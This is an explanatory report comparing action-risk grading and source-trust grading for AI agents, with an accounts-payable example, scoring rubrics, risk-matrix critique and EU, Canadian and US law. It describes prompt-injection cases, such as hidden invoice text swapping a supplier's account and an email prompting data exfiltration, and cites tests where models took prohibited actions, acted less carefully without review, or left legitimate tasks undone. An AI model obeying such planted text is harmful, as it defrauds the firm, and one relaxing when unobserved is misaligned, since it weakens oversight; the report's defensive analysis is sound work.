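# Risk-based classification of AI actions and provenance-based trust in inputs

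## Two questions a safety policy can ask

An AI-assisted decision system uses a computer model to help make a decision or carry it out. The model is now usually a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. At one end of the range, the model only advises, for example by summarising a contract or recommending a price, and a person decides what to do. At the other end is the agent, a language model connected to software tools that let it change things outside the conversation. A tool call is one request by an agent to a tool, such as a request to read a file or release a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, makes a similar distinction between generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, and agents, which can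 plan and act without a person stepping in.

A system's place on this range does not reliably show how much damage it can do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) compares an agent that runs unattended but can only read records with an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click. The unattended agent carries less risk when judged by its actions alone, although a separate rating for data authority can raise its risk again.

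No organisation can practically have a person check every step an AI agent takes, so its safety policy has to pick out the steps that get extra scrutiny. It can choose them by what a step does and how much harm it could cause, regardless of who or what proposed it, which is called risk-based classification. Under provenance-based trust, the choice depends on where the material behind the step came from. The six agencies recommend some of each. They say that agents should consider how far they can trust a data source, and that organisations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

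Each approach has its own terms. People who grade actions sort them into consequence tiers, classes of actions that share a level of possible harm and the same required safeguards. They also consider reversibility, which is how fully and easily someone can undo an action's effects in practice. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility and considers the result alongside severity and authorization, never as a substitute for them. People who grade inputs use integrity labels, which record how much they trust the sources that shaped a piece of data. Raising a label after an independent check is called endorsement. Both kinds of policy take effect at a gate, the point where the system allows an action, blocks it or sends it for review. A gate fails when it allows a harmful action (a miss) or blocks a harmless one (a false block).

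### An accounts-payable assistant

Suppose a company gives its accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers, an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads invoices emailed by suppliers, an internal wiki of payment rules, messages from staff, and another model's summaries of long supplier correspondence. It can look up records, draft replies, change a supplier's bank details, and release payments.

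Similar products exist. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the figures, matches each invoice to a supplier and drafts an entry for a supervisor to review. It can create a record for a new supplier, but the record is blocked until someone unblocks it, usually after phoning the supplier's finance department to confirm the bank account. Unlike the agent Microsoft describes, the imagined assistant can redirect money and send it.

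In business email compromise, someone uses business email to obtain an unauthorised transfer, typically by fooling the person who pays. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, puts losses from this fraud at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud among the crimes it ranks. An assistant that reads invoices gives fraudsters another target. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes an ordinary-looking invoice with hidden text that makes the assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. An employee who schedules the payment from the assistant's output then sends the money to the attacker.

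That attack is a prompt injection, text placed in material that a model reads and meant to make the model follow the text's author instead of its user. David C explains why it is hard to eliminate in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database can keep commands apart from the data they work on, but a language model receives one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nothing in that process separates an instruction from ordinary data, such as a sentence in an invoice.

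### Four cases

Under pure action grading, the gate sends every serious action to a person and lets minor ones pass. Under pure source grading, it allows any action prompted by a trusted source and holds any action prompted by an untrusted one. The table shows both policies applied to the payables assistant.

| | Minor action | Serious action |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted input** | A clerk asks for a supplier's payment history. Both policies allow the lookup. | **POLICIES DISAGREE.** The payables supervisor asks for a large payment. Action grading sends it for review; source grading allows it. |
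| **Untrusted input** | **POLICIES DISAGREE.** An invoice from an unknown sender prompts a search for the matching purchase order. Action grading allows it; source grading holds it. | Text in an emailed invoice asks for a change to the supplier's bank details. Both policies stop it. |

When a trusted person appears to ask for something serious, the request is usually honest, but it may come from a fraudster. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) describes fraudsters who break into legitimate email accounts and send requests from them. The request may also come from the trusted person, who may lack the authority to make it.

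*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested that possibility in simulated company systems. In one task, an accounts-payable supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice in the records lowers it to 50,000. The payment is forbidden in one version of the task, where the notice is already in force, and allowed in the other, where the notice takes effect later. Grading the source or the action cannot distinguish the versions, because the supervisor is equally trusted and the payment equally large in both. Sending the payment to review helps only if the reviewer finds the notice, and the reviewer has to spend the same effort when the payment is allowed.

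Zhao and Lin left out the software check that would normally refuse the forbidden action, so their results reflect the models' own judgement. Across 12 models, agents avoided the prohibited action in 88.0% of suspicious runs and finished 90.4% of legitimate ones. They handled both runs in a pair correctly 79.1% of the time. GPT 6 Astra took the prohibited action in only 0.9% of suspicious runs but left 15.8% of legitimate tasks unfinished. For Seed 2.1 Turbo, the least safe model tested, the figures were 37.3% and 9.4%. The share of suspicious runs with a prohibited action is a miss rate, but the share of unfinished legitimate tasks includes both false blocks and ordinary failures to complete the work, so it overstates how often models were too cautious.

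A follow-up with six models removed the records that settled whether the requester had permission. The agents went ahead in 10.3% of those runs, compared with 3.5% when the records clearly showed that the requester lacked permission. Without four privacy tasks, the gap shrinks to 1.8 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

The two questions can also lead to different answers when an action is minor but the input is untrusted. This is common for a payables assistant because outsiders write the invoices. David C relays a strict source rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's. A supplier has no right to search the firm's purchasing records, so an assistant reading the supplier's invoice would lose the lookup it needs to check that invoice.

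Letting all such small steps through is also risky. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, written as a routine follow-up about restructuring, that told an assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to an outside "compliance" system. Outside researchers had reported the attack in 2025, and it worked half the time in testing with one user request. Finding the address is a very minor action. The harm comes when the data leaves the company, and an action-graded gate would stop the submission only if its designers had put that kind of submission in a serious tier.

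### Two meanings of provenance

So far "provenance" has meant source trust, which concerns whether a given source may influence or instruct the system. The word can also refer to whether a human or a machine produced the content or made the decision. A rule whose requirements depend on this is an origin rule. For example, a firm has an origin rule if it requires a second signature whenever a model drafts a change of bank details, but not when a clerk makes the change.

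People easily confuse whether an AI wrote a text with whether its source can be trusted, perhaps because "the AI wrote it" sounds like a reason for distrust. In the payables office, the two questions can have different answers. A fraudster who types an invoice by hand is an untrusted source, even though the author is human. A controller is still a trusted source when she has a chatbot polish her message to the assistant. The other model's summaries are always machine-written, but how far the firm should trust one depends on the correspondence it summarises, because a summary of an email with malicious content can repeat that content.

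*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, ranks inputs purely by source. System instructions and messages from authenticated users rank highest, an internal knowledge base ranks above the open internet, and unverified third-party material ranks lowest. The ranking does not depend on whether a person wrote the words. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise attributes the problem to a third party who misleads the model from outside the conversation between user and AI.

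Microsoft's advice on mailboxes works as a source rule in practice. Microsoft recommends giving the Payables Agent an internal-only mailbox, hidden from suppliers, so that employees see each invoice before the agent does and can spot fraud. Forwarding an invoice is a simple form of endorsement only if the employee has checked it. Otherwise, the agent receives a stranger's unchecked text from a colleague's address.

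### Severity and likelihood

Risk, in the sense that engineers and insurers use, combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. The simplest version multiplies them:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{probability of harm} \times \text{size of harm}$$

Some invented figures show how each factor affects the expected loss. Suppose the assistant releases a payment of 50,000 at a colleague's request, and one in 10,000 such requests is fraudulent. The expected loss is 5. If it releases the same sum at the request of an unknown sender, and one in 50 such senders is a fraudster, the expected loss is 1,000. If it only drafts a reply to that sender, and a manipulated draft costs 20 to fix, the expected loss is 0.40. Judging these actions by amount alone would miss the 200-fold difference in risk between the two payments, and judging them by sender alone would treat the draft like the stranger's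 payment.

Action grading mostly estimates how large the harm would be, while source grading mostly estimates how likely it is. Shi and colleagues, for example, score actions on a "strictly impact-oriented" scale that leaves out likelihood. An unknown sender makes it likelier that the requested step serves somebody other than the user, but we can't tell from the sender's identity how much harm the step would do. OpenAI similarly describes an attacker as needing both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

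The two questions overlap. Fraudsters often ask for changes of bank details, so a request for one is more likely to be fraudulent. The six agencies' advice allows for this, because it recommends classing actions by likelihood as well as impact. A hostile source also affects severity, because the attacker chooses the action. David C rates the impact of a successful injection as the worst the attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools, which for the payables assistant means emptying the payment run.

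### The case for each approach

One reason to grade actions is that an organisation has a short list of tools and can work out in advance what damage each could do, whereas nobody can list every way to word a deceptive invoice. OpenAI argues that recognising a well-made injection is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context needed to judge it, and that designers should therefore limit the damage a successful one can do. David C likewise wants ordinary deterministic software to constrain what the system can do, since he doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent injection. *AgentTrust* (2026) places trust in individual actions rather than in the agent, because a single tool call can delete a file system or send secrets to an attacker. Another reason is that an action's grade holds whatever the cause. A payment to the wrong account loses the same amount whether a criminal planted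 the number, a thief used a clerk's login, or the model misread a digit. Google's *Focus on Agents* distinguishes malicious "rogue actions" from accidental ones, such as an email to the wrong Mike, and such an accident may involve no untrusted source.

The argument for grading sources is that an action reveals little about its purpose. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. In the payables office, a payment to a supplier's real account and a payment to a substituted one are the same tool call with a different account number. A gate that checks only the type of action and the amount must send both to a reviewer or neither. Sending both is a problem because reviewers tire. Microsoft's agent handles up to 500 invoices a day, and *A2AS* warns that employees cannot guarantee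 to verify invoice details at scale. A reviewer who knows that an account number came from an emailed PDF, and that the supplier file holds a different one, knows where to look. Source grading also applies to systems that only advise. An assistant that summarises supplier correspondence makes no payment call for a gate to stop, but a sentence planted in a letter can still change which account a clerk pays.

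## Scoring an action by its possible harm

A gate that treats serious actions differently needs a list of which actions are serious. Designers first choose the unit to grade, which may be a tool, a single call to that tool with its arguments (details such as the amount and the payee), or a whole workflow. They then score the unit on several dimensions of harm, combine the scores into a consequence tier, and attach safeguards to each tier. Published rubrics differ at every step, and the choice of unit or combining rule can change the tier of an ordinary supplier payment.

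Four rubrics assess risk in different ways. Shi and colleagues give a formula for scoring a single action. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, offer companies a scoring sheet for agents built in-house. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* sorts the actions a bank's agent can take into classes. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, define six properties that affect risk, so that they can vary one property at a time in a test and observe how a model responds. They don't turn these properties into scores, but their definitions are the most careful of the four.

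| Rubric | Unit | Dimensions | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | One action | Confidentiality, irreversibility, scope | Highest score |
| Liu and colleagues | A whole agent | Twelve, each scored 1 to 3, including reversibility, blast radius, data sensitivity, autonomy and memory | Highest score, plus an average |
| *Agent Reliability Profiles* | A deployed system | Twelve classes of action, from reading records to creating further agents, ordered by reversibility and consequence | None; the classes stay separate |
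| Shang and colleagues | One step in a test scenario | Harm intensity, scale, target susceptibility, system dependency, oversight, reversibility | None; each varies on its own |

### Choosing the unit

Grading by tool takes little work because a designer does it once, putting record lookups in a low tier and payment releases in a high one. But the arguments to a tool can change the stakes a thousandfold. Shang and colleagues illustrate harm intensity with a transfer of $500 and one of $500,000, which in the payables office would be calls to the same tool with different amounts. If the firm puts the payment tool in a low tier, the gate lets a large fraudulent transfer through. If it uses a high tier, a person has to review every small bill. The email tool has the same problem, since it can send a thank-you note to a supplier or the customer list to a stranger.

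Liu and colleagues grade the whole agent. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) does the same for agents in banks. Its risk score counts the tools registered to an agent, weighted by severity, and ignores how often the agent calls them. Such a grade helps a firm decide who should approve an agent before launch. It is little use at a gate that checks each action, because the agent's smallest lookup and its largest payment would get the same tier.

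*Agent Reliability Profiles* also describes whole systems, but it ties each description to a particular deployment. An agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same agent with production credentials. It also gives each deployment a list of permitted and prohibited classes of action, which a gate can enforce.

Some harms only show up when several calls are considered together. In an example from *Agent Reliability Profiles*, one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so the system can do something that none of the three could do alone. The payables assistant has a simpler version of this problem. Changing a supplier's bank details is a write to an internal record, and the twelve classes would most naturally group it with customer-database updates, which count as reversible. Releasing a wire transfer is four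 classes higher and counts as irreversible. Yet the new bank details determine where every later payment goes. A firm that grades calls one at a time should therefore grade this change by the payments that depend on it. Shang and colleagues call this property system dependency, and use it to distinguish a personal draft from an email template that the whole company uses.

Shi and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle such questions in advance. They argue from Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory, that no program can decide for every possible agent whether it will always stay within its permissions. That rules out a perfect check before the agent runs, but a firm can still grade a call the agent has proposed, because the call's arguments are there to read. Shi and colleagues also point out that such grading is limited, because a harmless-looking step may prepare for a destructive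 one.

An advisory system may never take a consequential action itself, so it makes sense to score the decision that a person will base on its output, much as the EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles* classifies drafts and recommendations as fully reversible, which is true only until somebody acts on them. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj come closer to scoring the decision with an impact scale of 1 to 10, on which a simple lookup scores 1, a recommendation to someone with authority over consequential decisions scores 5, and direct write access to a trading system with no human confirmation scores 10.

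### Choosing the dimensions

Shi and colleagues' formula has three dimensions. Confidentiality rises from public data to secrets and personal information. Irreversibility is how hard it is to return the system to its earlier state. Scope ranges from a single user's session to infrastructure that many customers share.

None of these dimensions directly measures the amount of money at stake. Payments of 500 and 500,000 to the same supplier reveal the same data, are equally hard to recall and affect one account, so they get the same score unless the firm counts the lost money as part of the cost of restoration. The sheet from Liu and colleagues has a similar gap. It includes a box for agents that process financial transactions, but ticking it changes only the recommended controls, not the tier. Grading each call separately makes no difference if no dimension depends on the argument that changed.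 Shang and colleagues avoid this by counting the amount of a transfer as part of harm intensity.

Additional rules distinguish neighbouring dimensions. Leaked credentials have the same harm intensity whether one person receives them or a thousand, because the number of recipients belongs under scale. Permanently deleting cache files is highly irreversible even if the files are unimportant. These rules keep raters from counting one fact twice, but they are hard to follow. When the team's reviewers audited test scenarios during development, they found that properties sometimes changed together when only one should have changed.

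Scoring becomes circular if a firm counts oversight as a dimension of harm. On Liu and colleagues' sheet, an agent gets the lowest autonomy score when a person must approve every action. If a firm uses the resulting tier to decide whether it needs approvals, the lower score that the approvals produced seems to justify dropping them. The firm can avoid this by scoring the harm as if no reviewer existed, choosing safeguards, and then recording the remaining risk separately.

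### Combining the scores

Suppose the payables firm scores each action from 1 to 5 on data sensitivity, irreversibility and reach. Releasing a payment reveals almost nothing, is very hard to undo and affects one supplier. A bulk email reminding a few hundred suppliers about missing paperwork would score near the middle on all three.

| Action | Sensitivity | Irreversibility | Reach | Average | Product | Maximum |
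|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a payment | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | **5** |
| Send a bulk reminder | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | **27** | 3 |

The reminder ranks as more serious by average and by product, while the payment ranks as more serious by maximum. The rankings differ because each rule rests on a different assumption about harm. Averaging is based on the assumption that a low score on one dimension makes up for a high score on another, which is false here because revealing no secrets doesn't make the payment any easier to recover. Taking the maximum suits dimensions that are separate ways for an action to go badly. Multiplication suits quantities that really multiply, such as the harm to each person and the number of people harmed, and it requires actual amounts.

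Scores from 1 to 5 usually only rank the levels, so the results of arithmetic depend on how the levels are numbered. If the firm relabels the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which would be reasonable if each level were about twice as bad as the last, the payment averages 6 and the reminder 4, so their order flips. If the firm numbers the levels from 0 to 4 instead, the product of the payment's scores drops to zero. The maximum gives the same order under any relabelling that keeps the levels in sequence and treats all three scales alike. It does require the same score to be about equally bad on each scale, so that a 5 for irreversibility is about as bad as a 5 for reach.

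Shi and colleagues use the maximum:

$$R_P = \max(r_{\text{conf}},\ r_{\text{rev}},\ r_{\text{scope}})$$

Here $R_P$ is the risk of the action, and the other terms are its scores for confidentiality, irreversibility and scope. Taking the maximum prevents two low scores from offsetting a high one. But the paper gives sending an email as an example of an action with the highest possible irreversibility. Every email the assistant sends, even a thank-you note, therefore scores as high as a payment.

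Liu and colleagues also worry about hidden severity, so a single score of 3 on any dimension puts an agent in their top tier. A single 2 is enough for the middle tier. An agent gets into the bottom tier only if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5. The average condition is redundant, because scores that are all 1 always average 1, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate the bottom tier from the middle one. Apart from a separate rating for autonomy, their rule sets the tier by the highest score across twelve dimensions.

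Agents tend to end up in the higher tiers because each has twelve chances to score a 2 or a 3. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four land in the top tier, three in the middle and none at the bottom. A code-autocomplete tool shares the middle tier with an agent that executes payments. A question-answering assistant reaches the top tier because it handles regulated data, although its average score is only 1.42. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That is a fair reason to reject averaging, but a firm that applies it to this many dimensions will have few agents it can treat as low-risk.

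Adding scores up has a different weakness: if every tool raises the total, a long list of harmless tools can make an agent look dangerous. To prevent this, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj weight tools by severity and cap the total, and they claim to prove that extra tools alone can never raise an agent's tier.

### Cox and the risk matrix

Risk managers were debating these problems long before anyone graded AI agents. Their usual tool is the risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood rating and a severity rating into a priority level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that organisations used matrices for everything from terrorism to highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who defends matrices, lists the main findings of Cox's mathematical analysis. A matrix can correctly and unambiguously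 compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give very different risks the same rating and rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Risk matrices perform worst when the more likely harms are smaller. For example, a matrix might set thresholds at a 50% likelihood and a loss of 50,000, and rate a risk low if it is below both and medium if it is above one.

| Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
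|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35,000 | Low | 14,000 |
| 60% | 15,000 | Medium | 9,000 |
| 15% | 60,000 | Medium | 9,000 |

Anyone who starts with the risks rated medium will be starting with the smaller ones, so choosing at random would work better. According to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, this pattern is quite common. It would be natural in the payables office, where clumsy drafts are frequent but do little harm, while misdirected payments are rare but expensive.

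*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) supports Cox's position and argues for measured quantities and probability distributions instead of ranks. Defenders reply that a matrix is a quick way to direct attention. Julian Talbot accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but he finds matrices effective for getting timely results from a workshop. He also objects that Cox's paper used poor definitions of consequence and lacked proper descriptions of likelihood. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices for presenting the main risks to senior managers without too much detail. Other researchers have tried to repair the method, and *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* reviews ways to show how uncertain each rating is.

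Better definitions would help raters choose the right cell, but they wouldn't distinguish between two very different risks that both belong there. Still, coarse ratings are less of a problem at a gate than in a budget, because a gate only has to sort actions into two or three groups. The only mistakes that matter at a gate are those that put an action in the wrong group.

Cox's finding about likelihood and severity doesn't apply to Shi and colleagues' formula, because it leaves out likelihood. The formula can still give very different harms the same score, as it does with the thank-you note and the payment. When an action's harm is already measured in money, the firm can avoid much of this problem by setting its limits in money instead of using the five-point scale.

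### Attaching safeguards to tiers

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sorts agent actions into three tiers in its guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. An agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone and medium-risk actions with an operator's knowledge, but waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. Either condition is enough to require approval, so even a small payment needs it if the payment is irreversible. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers in software, at the gateway that the agent's calls pass through. The reviewer should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history. If nobody answers in time, the system should send the request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

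Liu and colleagues attach safeguards to the agent as a whole. The bottom tier requires documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. The middle tier adds measures such as a kill switch, and the top tier may require outside validation or board approval. These measures mostly govern how a firm runs an agent, so the firm would still need a separate rule for deciding which payments to hold.

Shi and colleagues divide a score for trust in the inputs and the plan by the risk score. If the ratio is high, the action runs; if middling, the user must confirm; if low, the system blocks the action. They apply this to a December 2025 incident in which an AI phone reportedly got users' WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen. Its agent had tapped the screen faster than any person could while trying to buy tickets and flash-sale goods. Shi and colleagues set the risk at 0.9 because the taps submitted orders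 and payments. They trusted the user's request fully but gave the rapid tapping a trust score of 0.2, which lowers overall trust to 0.18. The resulting ratio of 0.2 is low enough to block the action, even though the user had asked for the tickets.

### What it costs to grade every call

Grading each call accounts for arguments that change between calls, but the gate then needs more information. A payment call includes the amount, but the gate has to look up whether the account number matches the supplier's file. It may also have to check how many people are on a mailing list or whether a file to be deleted has a backup. Free text is harder to grade because a person or another model has to read it. Software can do many of these checks before a call runs, but somebody has to update the rules as tools change.

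In return, people have less to review. Suppose the assistant proposes 500 payments a day, which is the daily limit on invoices for Microsoft's agent, and each review takes two minutes. Reviewing every payment would take nearly 17 hours. If the firm reviews only payments above 10,000 or to a recently changed account, and 40 qualify, reviewing them would take 80 minutes. These figures are invented, and AWS describes the same trade-off without measuring it. The saving is worthwhile only if few of the other 460 payments are harmful, and a fraudster could stay under the 10,000 threshold by splitting a large theft into small payments.

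Shang and colleagues' results are a reason not to let a model judge the stakes of its own calls, even though that would take even fewer resources. They tested 20 models on scenarios in which they changed one property at a time. When they removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. When they made an action affect more people or things, 14 of 78 did. In one scenario, models that had held back from sharing customers' personal data outside the company shared the same data once the user had approved it in advance and was no longer available. A model that becomes less careful when nobody can stop it shouldn't decide which of its actions need a reviewer. The test measured how models acted rather than how they assigned tiers, so it is indirect evidence about how well they would grade.

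### Whether raters agree

If two employees would put the same payment in different tiers, the gate's response depends on who filled in the form. Shi and colleagues scored their own case studies and report no comparison between raters. They list an existing benchmark for irreversibility but none for confidentiality or scope.

Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of their sheet, and they report no study of agreement either. In their own example, they give agents that execute payments a 1 for action authority, the score for systems that only read or advise. A 3, the score for full authority to carry out transactions, would move the agents from the middle tier to the top. They also score the payment agents as fully reversible, whereas *Agent Reliability Profiles* classes moving funds as irreversible.

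*Agent Reliability Profiles* proposes a test in which different institutions classify the same deployments, but it has no results yet. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj want the business owner to assign the impact score and the chief risk officer to countersign it. The countersignature may catch an obvious mistake, but it isn't an independent rating, because the risk officer has already seen the first score.

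The only agreement figures come from Shang and colleagues, and they cover judgments of safety, not grades of severity. Three people judged whether each of 84 agent actions was safe, and their observed agreement was 88.9%. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.76. Judging whether an agent had avoided a particular risk, as these raters did, is probably easier than placing the risk's severity on a scale. A firm could test agreement on severity by having two people separately grade the same past calls from its own records and checking how often they disagree about which ones need approval.

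## Laws that sort decisions by consequence

Most governments grade the use of an AI system, such as deciding who gets a loan or a school place, rather than the tool call or the agent. The European Union's AI Act, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and a 2025 memo to US federal agencies all do this, but they grade uses by different criteria and attach different rules to the results.

A benefits office is a good test case for all three. Suppose the office receives more claims than it can process promptly. A model estimates how likely each claimant is to qualify and ranks the claims accordingly. A caseworker reads the files from the top of the list and decides every claim, so the model never grants or refuses one. But a claimant near the bottom waits longer, and the caseworker opens that file knowing that it scored badly.

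### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires some others, such as chatbots, to disclose what they are, and leaves the rest mostly alone. Article 5 contains the bans, including one on social scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds two more from 2 December 2026, one on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

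Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 6 as amended in July 2026. The article sets out two ways for a system to become high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, when EU product law requires an independent body to assess that product. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, which is what the ranking system estimates.

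According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), high-risk systems are subject to requirements for risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database.

Article 6(3) offers a way out. An Annex III system escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exemption applies when the system does one of four things:

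- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The benefits office can't claim the exemption on the grounds that ranking only prepares for the caseworker's decision, because a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their economic situation. A model that estimates eligibility from income and work history does this. A program that only sorted claims by date of arrival would not be profiling, and it probably wouldn't be evaluating eligibility either.

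A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and hand over the reasoning if an authority asks. Article 6 does not require anyone to approve the reasoning first. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

The caseworker's presence doesn't take the office's system out of the high-risk tier. The European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 6 in May 2026, and according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it cannot change the system's purpose. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so oversight can't also be a reason for leaving the tier. This avoids the circularity in Liu and colleagues' scoring sheet. The draft also treats linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences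 a decision about an individual, so the office couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by having one model extract the claimant's income and another do the ranking.

Legislators did most of the grading by consequence when they wrote the list. Article 7 shows what they consider serious, because it sets the criteria the Commission must weigh before adding a use to Annex III. The criteria include the intensity of the harm, how many people it could affect, whether those people can opt out, how much weaker they are than the organisation using the system, and whether a person can override the system. The Commission must also weigh reversibility. Under Article 7, unlike in the software rubrics, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. If a wrongful refusal of benefits harmed a claimant's fundamental rights, the Commission couldn't treat it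 as easily reversible just because the office can pay the arrears later.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law. Its preamble attributes the delay to technical standards arriving late and national authorities being set up late. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that launched its ranking system this year and didn't change the design would therefore have almost four years to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the delay covers only the chapter on high-risk systems. Most of the Act's transparency duties have applied since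 August 2026.

### Canada's Directive

Canada grades each project separately. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into production, and must publish the result. It must repeat the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

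The questions in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* cover a project's effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. They also cover how long the decision's effects last, how reversible they are, the setting and the data. The answers produce a percentage score, which puts the project in one of four levels, I to IV. An older version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, described the levels by duration and reversibility alone, from brief, reversible effects at Level I to permanent, irreversible ones at Level IV.

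Some duties increase with the level. Projects at levels II to IV need peer review, and the Government of Canada (2025) asks in its guidance for at least one expert at levels II and III. Other duties, such as completing and publishing the assessment, apply at every level.

The ranking system falls under the Directive even if a caseworker signs the decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

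The level is harder to predict. The office can make up a late payment, which suggests a low level, but back pay won't restore a home that a claimant lost while waiting. One published Government of Canada assessment, for a machine-learning tool in employment-insurance work, suggests that the duties for a tool used close to a benefit decision can be light. The department had to explain in plain language what the tool does, what data it uses and which factors mattered most, but the assessment lists "None" for both staff training and approval to operate.

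### The US test for high-impact AI

US federal agencies use a single threshold to classify AI. Memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, from the White House budget office (OMB), requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact AI", including testing before deployment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, according to the test quoted in Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

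The previous administration had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, which the updated guidelines merge. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes the merged category as simpler for agencies but narrower, since it focuses on systems with demonstrable, significant consequences.

The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from OPM, the government's personnel office, explains how. The agency determines that the output is not a principal basis for the decision, and an official notifies the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. If the use stays high-impact, the agency must adopt the safeguards or ask that officer to waive particular ones.

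Benefits are within the memo's subject matter. The consultancy ML Strategies (2025) lists access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment "and other programs" among the decisions the memo covers. The remaining question is whether the ranking is a principal basis for the decision. It is if caseworkers refuse low-ranked files after only a glance, but the agency can reasonably argue that it isn't if the ranking only sets the order in which caseworkers study each file.

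| | EU AI Act | Canada's Directive | US memo M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Providers and users, public or private | Federal departments | Federal agencies |
| **Why benefits count** | Annex III lists eligibility for essential benefits | The decision affects the claimant's rights or interests | The decision affects access to a government programme |
| **Influence needed** | Material influence, with no exemption for profiling | Any support for the decision | A principal basis for the decision |
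| **Tiers** | Prohibited, high-risk, transparency duties, the rest | Levels I to IV | High-impact or not |
| **The ranking system** | High-risk | Covered, at a level that depends on the assessment | High-impact if caseworkers lean on the ranking |

All three laws treat a decision about benefits as serious, regardless of how advanced the model is, and none exempts an agency just because a person signs the decision. They differ in how much the system must contribute to the decision before the law applies. Canada requires the least and the United States the most, so an agency whose caseworkers actually read every file could have duties under the Canadian law but not the American one.

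### Origin comes before consequence

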